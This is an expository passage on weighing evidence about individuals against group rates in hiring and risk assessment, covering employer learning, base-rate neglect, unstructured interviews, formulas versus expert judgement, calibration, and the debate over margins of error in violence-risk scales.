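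Suppose that real performance accounts for 50% of the variation in ratings, a shared bias for 15%, and each supervisor's own errors for the other 35%. Two supervisors' ratings will correlate at 0.65, and an employer who averages three ratings will calculate a reliability of 0.85. But only 65% of the variation in that average reflects real performance, and adding more raters from the same workplace could not raise that share above 77%. The employer cannot tell from the correlation between supervisors how much of their agreement comes from shared bias.

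Several ratings of one person can be based on a single anecdote. If three managers mark someone down because of the same missed deadline, and two of them only heard about it, the employer has one observation, not three. Employers can notice this more easily if they ask each rater what they saw for themselves and collect the ratings before the raters discuss them.

Supervisors can also disagree because they see different parts of the job. One of a manager's superiors may see the budgets while another sees how the manager treats junior staff, and both may be right about what they saw. This might partly explain why supervisors agree less about managers. Averaging their ratings is still sensible because it covers more of the job.

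### Counting the work itself

Some jobs produce a count that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1988 study that measured how many items per minute supermarket cashiers processed in each of four weeks. A single week's figure had a reliability of 0.80, and the four-week average had a reliability of 0.95.

Suppose cashiers trained at one branch average 20 items a minute and those trained at another average 24. Two cashiers, one from each branch, work at the same speed in the first week. Kelley's formula then gives estimates of their usual speeds that differ by 0.8 items a minute. If their speeds are still equal after four weeks, the estimates differ by 0.2, which hardly anyone would notice.

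These figures can be compared with those for selection methods, because the square of a validity and a reliability are both the share of the variation in scores that reflects what the employer wants to know. The table gives the share of a gap between two groups that remains between two people, one from each group, with the same result.

| What the employer has | Share of the group gap that remains |
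|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | 96% |
| Work sample | 89% |
| Structured interview | 82% |
| One supervisor's rating | 35% |
| One week of a cashier's speed | 20% |
| Three independent supervisors' ratings | 15% |
| Four weeks of a cashier's speed | 5% |

The rows for interviews and work samples are about future performance in the whole job, while those for cashiers are about speed alone. The rows for ratings assume that supervisors share no bias. But the difference between the two halves of the table is too large for these details to explain. Most of the group information is still relevant after an hour with an applicant, but a few months of watching them work can make most of it redundant.

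Counts have their own weaknesses. A cashier in a branch where customers buy full trolleys may process more items a minute than an equally quick colleague in a branch where people buy sandwiches. This advantage recurs every week, so it raises the count's reliability without reflecting anything about the cashier. Speed also doesn't measure accuracy or patience with customers. A record is good evidence only about similar work. Four weeks at the till would be weak evidence of whether the cashier could run the shop, so the success rate of people promoted from the till might be useful again.

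### How pay follows the record

Few jobs produce counts as clear as a cashier's. Economists have used wages to study how quickly employers learn about workers. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, looked for signs that statistical discrimination by schooling fades over a career.

This is hard to test because employers know things about workers that researchers don't. If better-educated men earn more, employers may be paying for schooling as a sign of ability, or for something they noticed at interview that happens to go with schooling. Altonji and Pierret got round this by using test scores that employers could not see. The men in their data, from a long-running US survey of young people, had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures verbal and mathematical skills. If employers learn about ability by watching people work, wages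 should gradually come to reflect the hidden scores more and depend less on schooling.

A study of 2,976 men found that at the start of a career, each extra year of schooling went with wages about 8.3% higher, while test scores had almost no effect. Ten years later, each extra year of schooling went with wages about 6.0% higher, and a man whose test score was one standard deviation higher earned about 7% more. Other facts that employers could not easily see, such as the father's education and an older sibling's wage, also became more strongly related to wages over time.

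The return to schooling falls only in comparisons between men with the same test score. Otherwise, what employers learn about workers gives no reason for it to change. If employers pay graduates their correct average at the start, they later find that the average was right and learn which graduates are better or worse than it.

Schooling still mattered after ten years, since its return had fallen by only a little over a quarter. It may make people better at their work in ways that the test doesn't measure, and employers may still have been learning about them.

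*The Speed of Employer Learning* (Lange, 2007) estimates that employers' initial errors fall by half within three years. If each year brings the same amount of independent evidence, one year's evidence has a reliability of 0.25. Employers would correct a quarter of their initial error in the first year and about three-quarters in ten years. This is far slower than the four weeks that were enough for cashiers, probably because most jobs have no single measure of output and a worker's overall value takes longer to become clear. Lange also calculates from this estimate that, under a wide range of assumptions, less than 25% of the gain from schooling comes from its value as a sign of ability.

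The wage pattern could also reflect differences in training. If firms give more training to men who learn quickly, these men's wages will pull ahead even if their employers knew their ability from the first day. Altonji and Pierret repeated the analysis with controls for job training, but surveys record courses much better than what people learn from colleagues. Their model also assumes that every employer sees the same record and competes for the worker. If only the current employer knows how good someone is, it can delay raising their pay, so wages will change more slowly than the employer's opinion.

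Altonji and Pierret found little evidence of the same pattern for race. If employers had paid young black men according to a group average and then learned about them individually, the pay gap between black and white men with equal test scores should have shrunk over their careers. They conclude, with some caveats, that judging people by group averages explains only a small part of the racial gap in wages. The gap may still come partly from employers' mistaken beliefs, or from discrimination that has nothing to do with information, and a longer record would not necessarily remove either.

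The study also covers only the wages of men who had jobs, not hiring decisions. An employer who overrates a group will hire its members and discover the mistake, but one who underrates a group will turn its members away and never see the evidence that would correct it.

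## Common errors in weighing the person against the group

An employer with accurate figures about a group can still misjudge its members by giving the group rate too little weight, an error called base-rate neglect. The best-known evidence for it is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that a panel of psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful 45-year-old who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

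Nobody knows exactly how much likelier an engineer is than a lawyer to fit Jack's description, but this likelihood ratio is the same for both sets of participants. The second set's odds should therefore be about 5.4 times the first set's (7/3 divided by 3/7). If the first set thinks there is a 50% chance that a man is an engineer, the second should say 84%.

| What participants knew about the man | Told of 30 engineers | Told of 70 engineers |
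|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 70% |
| Dick's description | 50% | 50% |
| Average over the five descriptions | 50% | 55% |

The first row shows that participants understood the group rate and used it when they had no other information. Kahneman and Tversky wrote Dick's description to give no clue to his profession. He was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which fits an engineer and a lawyer equally well. The description's likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimates should have stayed at 30% and 70%.

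Another of the experiments suggests that people neglect the rate even when they don't think the description is very good evidence. Psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., which a psychologist had supposedly written from personality tests, and ranked nine subjects by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% thought computer science likelier than humanities or education, although other participants had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. Yet the graduate students' median guess was that predictions from such tests would pick the right subject only 23% of the time.

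Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argues that psychologists have overstated this result. Across the wider literature, people almost always use the group rate to some extent. They use it more when they have learned it from experience, when the problem is stated in counts instead of probabilities, and when the rate is reliable and more informative than the details about the person. Kahneman and Tversky's own data fit this view, since the difference between 50% and 55% was too large to be chance. But the difference was far smaller than it should have been, so the dispute is partly about whether such a small effect should be called neglect.

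Koehler also objects to using Bayes' rule as the standard when nobody has checked its assumptions. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, argue that the problem has no Bayesian solution, because it gives a number for the group but none for the stereotype. That is a good reason not to call 50% the wrong answer for Jack. It doesn't explain why two sets of people given opposite group rates gave nearly the same answers, or why Dick's description changed anyone's estimate. Gigerenzer (1991) thinks that most of the supposed errors in this research, including base-rate neglect, don't violate probability theory. Participants could defend their answers if, for example, they doubted that the descriptions were chosen at random.

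*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a reply to Koehler, accepts much of the critique but defends laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as useful. That seems right for hiring, where an employer can often count how many of a scheme's graduates turned out to be capable and knows that the next applicant comes from the same scheme.

People can check themselves for base-rate neglect by repeating Kahneman and Tversky's comparison. An interviewer who thinks a scheme A graduate is 70% likely to be capable, when 30% of the scheme's graduates are, can ask what the estimate would be if the rate were 60%. If the answer is still about 70%, the interviewer is ignoring the rate. That is reasonable only if the evidence about the person is nearly conclusive, and an ordinary interview is far from conclusive.

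### Irrelevant details

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley described the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information makes people rely less on a relevant fact. People who learned only that a student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, made strong predictions about his grades. Their predictions were more moderate if they also learned, for instance, how many plants he kept.

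*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) repeated this with 160 students, who predicted the grades of a student called Robert. Participants were to predict 3.0, the average grade at their university, if they thought they had no useful information. The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0 on average. The irrelevant details included that Robert was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Tetlock and Boettger told some participants beforehand that they would have to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview.

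| | Hours of study only | Hours of study and irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Not expecting an interview | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Expecting an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Participants who expected to explain themselves in an interview nearly abandoned the one useful fact. Their notes suggest that they drew conclusions from irrelevant details. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. When the extra details were relevant and pointed the same way, these participants made bolder predictions than the others, so the prospect of an interview did not simply make them cautious. They seem to have tried harder to use everything they had read, useful or not. Asking a hiring panel to justify its choices may therefore make it reason more carefully about irrelevant facts.

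Dilution moves an estimate towards the average, as Kelley's formula does, but the right size for that move depends on how reliable the useful evidence is, and the student's plants don't affect that. A diluted prediction can still happen to be more accurate, since people who hear only one striking fact often make predictions that are too extreme. Hours of study may well be a weaker guide to grades than these participants assumed. Tetlock and Boettger think the effect is most clearly an error in experiments with marbles drawn from bags, where the correct answer is known.

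*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people's tendency to assume that whatever they hear is relevant. This can't easily explain all of it, because Tetlock and Boettger told participants that the information might not be useful. Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* gives another explanation, that irrelevant details affect how well the person fits the picture of, say, a hard-working student. Atypical details weaken the prediction, while typical ones can leave it unchanged or make it more extreme. Because an employer can't correct for irrelevant details by always adjusting in one direction, it is safer to keep them out of the file.

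### Interviews that make predictions worse

An unstructured interview, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, produces a lot of irrelevant detail. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best single predictor. Most also predicted a second student's grades from the same kind of background information, without an interview. In a second experiment, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. The table shows the correlations between predictions and actual grades.

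| Prediction from | Conducting the interview | Watching the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Participants without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Participants with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In the first experiment, interviewing halved the correlation. Participants would have done best by copying the earlier grade average, which they had in front of them.

After a break halfway through, some of the interviewees secretly gave meaningless answers, choosing yes or no by the first letters of the last two words in each question. None of the interviews broke down, and the interviewers who got these answers were as likely as the others to say that they had learned something valuable. In the second experiment, half the recordings contained only such answers. Even after participants learned this, 19 of the 32 who had watched one thought it was a real interview.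 Dana and colleagues then described the methods to another 169 students and asked which would help them most. Of these students, 57% thought an interview with random answers would be better than no interview.

Dana and colleagues think interviewers can build a coherent story from almost any set of answers. They describe a candidate who impressed a panel by staying calm despite arriving 25 minutes late. She had been given the wrong time and thought she was early, but no one on the panel asked a question that would have revealed this.

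The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that they inspire false confidence. The first experiment had only seven sets of grades to predict, and in the second, where earlier grades were a poorer guide, the interview made no real difference. The interviewers were students, and few employers have anything that predicts job performance as well as earlier grades predict later ones. Dana and colleagues recommend not using unstructured interviews for selection, but an employer with no other evidence might gain a little from one, since their average validity is low but not zero. The risk of harm is greatest when the employer already has a better predictor, such as a work sample or a performance record.

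Interviewers can protect themselves by writing down a forecast before the interview. If they want to change it afterwards, they should be able to name the answer that changed their mind and say what they would have concluded from the opposite answer. An answer that raised their opinion of the candidate isn't evidence if the opposite answer would have raised it too.

### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

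The students fell for meaningless answers partly because they could combine the evidence however they liked. A formula, meaning any fixed rule that turns recorded facts into a prediction, doesn't allow this. The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with expert judgement in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. His comparison is relevant to group rates because a statistical formula in effect predicts for each person whatever usually happened to earlier people with the same recorded facts.

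An early example in Meehl's book is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each prisoner a point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job, and predicted that those with at least ten would keep to their parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares his results with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions of success were correct 85% and 80% of the time, and their predictions of failure 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's predictions of success were correct 86% of the time, and his predictions of failure 51% of the time. His method also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists left some as uncertain.

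Two later reviews found much the same across many subjects. William Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons of formulas with experts. Formulas were clearly better, by about five percentage points or more, in 46% of them, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. The rest were close. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured formulas and 10% favoured experts.

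Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from scoring both sides on their averages. Suppose that 70% of past prisoners with a certain set of recorded facts kept to their parole. If the future resembles the past, predicting success for all such prisoners is right 70% of the time. An expert who knows only the same facts and predicts success for 70% of these prisoners is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The expert can do better than the formula only by knowing something the formula leaves out. The argument covers questions with a short list of possible outcomes and recordable facts. Meehl thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions.

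Some psychologists rejected applying group probabilities to individuals at all. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, the delinquent will either reoffend or not, and the causes lie in the delinquent's own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine by arguing that if every patient were unique in that sense, doctors couldn't learn from earlier patients either.

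Meehl uses his broken-leg case to concede what is right in Allport's view. A formula predicts from past behaviour that Professor Glotz has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should put the chance near zero. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the records.

Bayes' rule determines how strong a fact must be to justify such an override. A 90% chance that Glotz will go out is odds of 9:1, so the fact must be more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this condition. If he looks tired, as he does on 40% of the Fridays when he stays in and 20% of the others, the odds fall to 4.5:1, and he is still 82% likely to go. Someone who overrides the formula because Glotz looks tired gives relevant evidence too much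 weight.

### How often people are right to override

Meehl accepted that experts might notice broken legs, but said we could count how often their exceptions turn out to be right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) for American judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Some judges therefore know or notice something useful, but a judge's confidence is unlikely to show which ones do.

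Hiring data show a similar pattern. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants high, middle or low, and managers could ignore the result. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that testing raised the average time new staff stayed by about 15%. Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires.

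Sometimes a manager took a middle-band applicant over a high-band one, and the firm later hired the high-band applicant for another post. According to Carrier Management (2015), these high-band applicants stayed about 8% longer than those chosen over them. The typical stay was about three months, so the difference was about a week. Length of stay is also only one part of being good at a job, and a manager might reasonably prefer a better worker who leaves sooner.

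Overrides fail mainly because of false alarms. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. Two of its 20 errors are broken legs, cases where an unusual fact about the person makes the formula's prediction wrong. An expert spots and overrides both, and also overrides ten other cases that look like broken legs but aren't. The formula was right about roughly eight of those ten, so the expert turns eight correct predictions into errors and two errors into correct predictions. Including the two real broken legs, the number of correct predictions falls from 80 to 76. Overriding yes-or-no predictions raises the number of correct ones only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

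Before overriding the formula, an assessor should therefore be able to name a fact that it did not use, or used wrongly, and explain why that fact is strong enough to reverse the prediction. An error in the formula's data meets this standard, but a general impression that the candidate seems unusually good does not, partly because the formula may already include whatever caused that impression. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a tool for screening calls to a child-abuse hotline, which displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendations when the score was wrong, so they caught some of the mistakes.

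Dana and colleagues point out that Meehl's way of counting treats all errors as equally bad. If hiring a dangerous driver is ten times as bad for a bus company as rejecting a safe one, the company should reject anyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. It could then reject up to ten safe drivers for every dangerous one. Some overrides can therefore be reasonable even though most of them are mistaken, but only if the mistakes are of the less serious kind, which here means rejecting safe drivers.

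### How far stereotypes colour the evidence

Group membership can also influence a judgement by changing how the assessor interprets the evidence about the person. In the 1996 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard found that the average effect on people's stated judgements was r = 0.71 for highly relevant personal information and 0.25 for group membership. Squaring these correlations shows that personal information explained about 50% of the variation in judgements and group membership about 6%. On this evidence, people who know something clearly relevant about a person judge mostly by that. But the figures depend on how striking the researchers made the information, and even a large effect may be smaller or larger than it should be.

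In a 2018 study using reaction-time measures, the psychologists Rubinstein, Jussim and Stevens found that a person's group had less effect when the information about that person was more diagnostic, meaning it revealed more about the trait in question. People therefore adjust in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but we would need to know how strong the evidence was to tell whether they adjust far enough.

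Some studies are weak tests of whether facts about a person overcome stereotypes. In the first experiment of *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (2024), 205 people memorised facts about two men, one heavier than the other. Some participants learned that the heavier man was hard-working and the other lazy, and their reaction times fitted those descriptions. But participants who learned only the men's weights did not associate the heavier man with laziness, so there was little stereotype for the facts to overcome.

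The 2025 review by Rubinstein and Jussim distinguishes beliefs about a person from feelings towards them. Specific facts about the person usually shift reaction-time measures of beliefs, such as whether someone is intelligent, but have little or no effect on measures of liking. An interviewer could therefore accept that a candidate is competent and still prefer somebody else. In the weight experiment, however, participants' feelings changed along with their beliefs. Other studies found that visual reminders of a person's group increase the group's effect on judgements, which is a reason to leave photographs out of application files.

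In a meta-analysis of 1,153 effects from 201 studies, Bettencourt et al. (2015) examined whether people judge members of different groups alike when the personal information is the same, which Kunda and Thagard's figures can't settle. Bettencourt et al. concluded that personal information does not always override stereotypes. The direction of the bias varies. In one study they describe, white participants rated a strong black law school applicant above an identical white one, and a weak black applicant below an identical white one. An admissions office that compared only the two groups' average ratings could miss this bias, because the two differences would partly cancel out.

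Group membership can influence a judgement more when information about the person is ambiguous. Bettencourt et al. list clear personal information among the conditions that make people rely on the individual. When a reference is vague or a work sample is mixed, the evaluator has to interpret it, and may interpret the same evidence differently for people from different groups.

In the example of the two training schemes, suppose a candidate from each produces the same mixed work, which is no evidence either way. The probabilities should stay at 30% for scheme A and 60% for scheme B. An assessor who expects more from scheme B treats the work as a pass on the weak test for the scheme B candidate and as a failure for the scheme A candidate. The estimates become 22% for A and 69% for B, and the gap grows from 30 points to 47. The assessor has counted the scheme twice, once in the starting probability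 and again in reading the work. This error is hard to notice because it feels like judging on the evidence.

A small bias can have large effects when many decisions depend on it. *Bias in Context*, a meta-analysis of experiments that varied both the gender and the qualifications of job candidates, found that being a woman lowered a candidate's rating by 0.30 standard deviations, while better qualifications raised it by 1.61. If ratings follow a bell curve, a man gets a higher rating than an equally qualified woman 58% of the time, and a better-qualified candidate gets a higher rating than a less qualified one 87% of the time. Qualifications matter more, but the candidates on a shortlist often have similar qualifications, and then a small bias can decide who gets the job.

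Suppose equal numbers of equally able men and women apply to a large firm, which hires the top-rated tenth of applicants. With a bias of 0.30 against women, women get 37% of the jobs. If the firm later promotes the top tenth of its staff twice, on new ratings with the same bias, women make up only about 17% of those who reach the top. No single rating would look unreasonable. *Bias in Context* likewise reports simulations in which small biases led to substantial discrimination and lost productivity, and even extremely valid assessments did not remove the problem.

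An employer can reduce this kind of bias by having someone mark work samples and written answers against a standard fixed in advance, without knowing who produced them. If the group rate is still informative and the employer is allowed to use it, they can combine it with the mark afterwards, so that it counts only once.

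## Checking a probability given to one person

After weighing the group rate against other evidence, an employer might conclude that a candidate has a 30% chance of being capable. If she gets the job, whether she turns out to be capable or not, the result won't show that 30% was right. Nor would her success prove the estimate wrong, because if it is right, about three in ten such candidates should succeed. One person's result can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

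The result is still weak evidence about who forecasts well. Suppose a colleague had given the same candidate a 60% chance of being capable, against the employer's 30%. If she is capable, the likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, in the colleague's favour. If she isn't, it is 70/40, or 1.75, in the employer's favour. Both ratios are only slightly higher than the 1.5 from a candidate's pass on the weak test.

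### Calibration

Records of many people are more useful than a single outcome for checking a forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the people given a 30% probability of having a trait turn out to have it, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster gives. Weather forecasts use the same idea, though many people misunderstand them. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, describes a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and others thought that the figure described how much rain would fall. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day three times in ten, which anyone can check against the records.

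A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In Dawid's example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who gives 0% or 100% and is always right.

The same thing happens with the two training schemes. Suppose each scheme has 1,000 graduates, 900 of the 2,000 graduates are capable, and five forecasters know different things about them.

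| What the forecaster uses | Forecasts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% for everyone | 0.248 |
| The scheme | 30% or 60% | 0.225 |
| The strong test | 8% or 88% | 0.090 |
| The scheme and the strong test | 5%, 14%, 79% or 93% | 0.086 |
| A crystal ball | 0% or 100% | 0 |

All five are calibrated. The forecaster who gives everyone 45% can't tell any two people apart. The one who uses the schemes can tell scheme A graduates from scheme B graduates, but gives all 1,000 scheme A graduates the same 30%, although 300 are capable and 700 are not. The average squared error distinguishes the forecasters because it falls as forecasts get closer to what happens to each person.

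Calibration within subgroups is a stricter requirement. The forecaster who uses only the strong test gives everyone who passes an 88% chance of being capable. But 79% of the passers from scheme A are capable, and 93% of those from scheme B, so the forecasts are too high for scheme A and too low for scheme B. Similarly, the forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain fails when only odd-numbered days are checked.

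Dawid would require forecasters to be calibrated within every subgroup that their own information can pick out. If two forecasters have the same information and both meet this requirement, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows. Outcomes alone can therefore settle what probability to give each individual, without anyone assuming that the individual has a "true" probability. But the probability is only right relative to the forecasters' information, and Dawid adds that there is usually no way to compute it.

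There are often too few records even for the simple check. If an employer correctly gives 100 people a 30% chance of being capable, luck can easily produce anywhere from 21 to 39 capable people. With 25 people, the capable share can easily fall anywhere from about 12% to 48%. Employers also rarely hire people with a 30% chance, so most of their records are of people with high forecasts. To check their low forecasts, they would have to hire a few people they would normally reject.

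### Whether the figure belongs to the person

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetics company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The company's figure describes a group, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether it also describes Jolie.

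The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as the frequency that a result approaches in an ever longer sequence of similar cases. One person's death is not a sequence, so he wrote in 1928 that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, has "no meaning at all for us", even if we know the person's health in detail. Yap retells his example of Mr. X, an insured man of forty, in which the probability of death is a property of the insured men as a group and not of Mr. X.

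Von Mises supported this by noting that such a man belongs to many groups with different death rates. Broad (1937), reviewing the book, replied that this argument is relevant to a different point. On von Mises's definition, asking for one man's probability of surviving the year would be meaningless even if he belonged to only one group. The variety of groups is a separate difficulty, the reference class problem.

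An insurer can accept von Mises's view because its profit depends on thousands of policies together. The view is much less useful to a patient choosing a treatment or an employer filling one vacancy. They still have to decide, and the rate in a group is often the best information they have.

Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, proposes reading such figures as degrees of belief. His example is a group of low-risk patients, 3% of whom will have a heart attack within ten years. Doctors often treat the 3% as a property of each patient, like the chance of rolling grey on a hundred-sided die with three grey faces. Fuller objects that studies don't examine patients the way one could examine the die. They count outcomes, as if counting the grey balls in an urn. If someone draws a ball without looking, it is already grey or not, and 3% is how strongly they should believe that it is grey.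 This reading doesn't require assuming that heart attacks happen by chance, or that all the patients are equally likely to have one.

This reading also changes what it means for a drug to lower a patient's risk. If the same patients all took a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, 2% would have a heart attack. Fuller's doctor compares two degrees of belief that this patient will have a heart attack, 3% without the drug and 2% with it. The drug could produce this difference by preventing heart attacks in 3% of patients and causing them in 2%, so the difference doesn't mean that it prevents a heart attack in exactly one patient in a hundred.

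Devanesan agrees that a doctor who knows only the 3% figure should adopt it as their degree of belief. But doctors always know more, and Fuller's proposal doesn't tell them how to use the additional information. Suppose a patient takes two drugs, and studies have measured the effect of each drug alone. The effects might add up or cancel out, or the combination might do harm. Devanesan argues that unless the doctor has some way to estimate how the drugs interact, there is no rational degree of belief to adopt. The doctor needs a causal model of the patient's condition.

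Fuller would answer that the doctor can start from 3% and update it with the other evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. He admits that part of the problem remains, since the 3% is a fact about the population. Devanesan is right that most of the difficulty is in the updating, but he goes too far in concluding that the doctor can have no rational degree of belief. The doctor must still decide whether to prescribe both drugs, and can at least ask how often drugs of these kinds interact badly.

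Even with plentiful data, it can be unclear which frequency to use. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his chance of failing is the share of his other exams that he has failed, and another is the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. Someone with the full records should use them to estimate both Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty, and combine the two, but Dawid warns that it is far from obvious how to do this.

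### The dispute over violence-risk scales

Disagreement about individual probabilities has practical consequences in criminal justice. Psychologists have developed scales that estimate how likely an offender is to be violent again. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories by their scores on recorded facts about them. Of the 618 violent offenders in its data, 192 (31%) committed another violent act during a follow-up of up to ten years.

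In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that this scale and others like it were too imprecise to use for individuals. They calculated a margin of error for the rate in each category and another for each member, and concluded that the individual margins made the results "virtually meaningless". The statisticians Imrey and Dawid rejected the calculation in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015). The table gives the figures for five of the nine categories.

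| Category | People | Violent again | Range for the group, Hart and colleagues | Range for the group, Imrey and Dawid | Range for one member, Hart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 2–6% | 0–79% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 9–16% | 0–84% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 27–35% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 53–67% | 7–96% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 76–89% | 21–100% |

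Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated both of their ranges with a standard formula for the margin of error of a percentage in a sample. They set the sample size to the number of people in the category for the group ranges and to 1 for the individual ranges.

They illustrated the method with a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise. Over 10,000 deals, the formula gives a range of 74% to 76% for the share that the player wins. For a single deal, it gives 12% to 99%. But the player's chance of winning one deal is exactly 75%, because 39 of the 52 cards win. The 75% already accounts for not knowing which card will come up, so the range from 12% to 99% wrongly implies that the 75% is itself uncertain.

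Imrey and Dawid think Hart and colleagues made the same mistake with the offenders. More data will reduce our uncertainty about the rate in a category. But even if we know the rate exactly, data on other people will not remove our uncertainty about what one member will do. The formula measures only uncertainty about the rate. Entering a sample size of 1 while keeping the observed 35% describes an impossible sample, because the rate for one person can only be 0% or 100%.

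With a rate of 13%, the formula gives a range of 8% to 21% for 107 offenders and 12.8% to 13.2% for 100,000. Entering 1 as the number of offenders gives 0% to 84%, however many offenders the researchers have studied. If this were a good reason to reject the scales, it would also be a reason to reject life insurance tables. A 95% range should include the true figure about 95% of the time, but the range for one person can include it less often. If someone's risk is really 20%, the range from a sample of that one person is 0% to 79% when he isn't violent and 21% to 100% when he is, so it includes the true figure only 80% of the time.

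Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, had already objected that with 1 in the formula the results "just don't mean anything". They also asked what "individual risk" could mean when all we know about someone is his category. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, accepted some of the criticism of their method. But they argued that if their ranges were wrong, the precision of an individual estimate was unknown or impossible to calculate, which was just as unacceptable in a test that courts use.

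One person's risk of being violent again is impossible to calculate from group data that record only one outcome per person. Imrey and Dawid imagine a category in which everyone has a 60% risk, and another in which 60% of people are certain to be violent again and the rest never will be. If we follow two people chosen at random from either category, the chance that both are violent again is 36%, the chance that only one is 48%, and the chance that neither is 16%. Larger samples don't help, because the two categories still produce the same data.

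We could tell them apart by observing each person repeatedly, as doctors do with migraines or epileptic seizures, but we can't do that with violent reoffending. Even with repeated observations, a person's risk might change while we measure it, because one outcome might affect the next. Dawid mentions that committing a new offence might itself make further offences more likely.

The same limit applies to every other way of assessing risk, including a psychiatrist's opinion. Imrey and Dawid conclude that courts would have to stop assessing risk altogether if they needed a narrow range for each offender's own risk.

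Suppose a parole board is deciding about 100 people from a group with a 35% rate of violent reoffending, and knows nothing else about them. If it detains them all, it prevents about 35 from being violent again and detains about 65 who would not have been. These numbers are the same whether each person has a 35% risk or 35 of them are certain to reoffend, so not knowing how risk is spread within the group gives the board no reason to decide differently. The spread does affect whether further investigation is worthwhile. If 35 people are certain to reoffend, a better assessment could in principle identify them, but if all 100 have the same risk, no assessment could separate those who will reoffend from those who won't.

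The scales have more ordinary weaknesses. Using their own ranges for the groups, Hart and colleagues found only three clearly distinct levels of risk among the nine categories. Imrey and Dawid found five by assuming that risk rises steadily with the score and using the data from all the categories to estimate each one. Their narrower ranges depend on that assumption, which is reasonable, but the observed rate in category 5 is at the very top of its new range, and the rate in category 9 is well above its new range.

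Small samples also make estimates imprecise. In 2013 Hart and Cooke built a new scale from the records of 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom had offended again or come under investigation. They found very wide margins of error, which they took to apply to individuals. Imrey and Dawid show that the margins applied to groups of people with the same score, and that more data would narrow them. A scale may also work badly in a different country or decade, and two scales may put the same person at different levels of risk with no objective reason to prefer either.

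### When two models disagree

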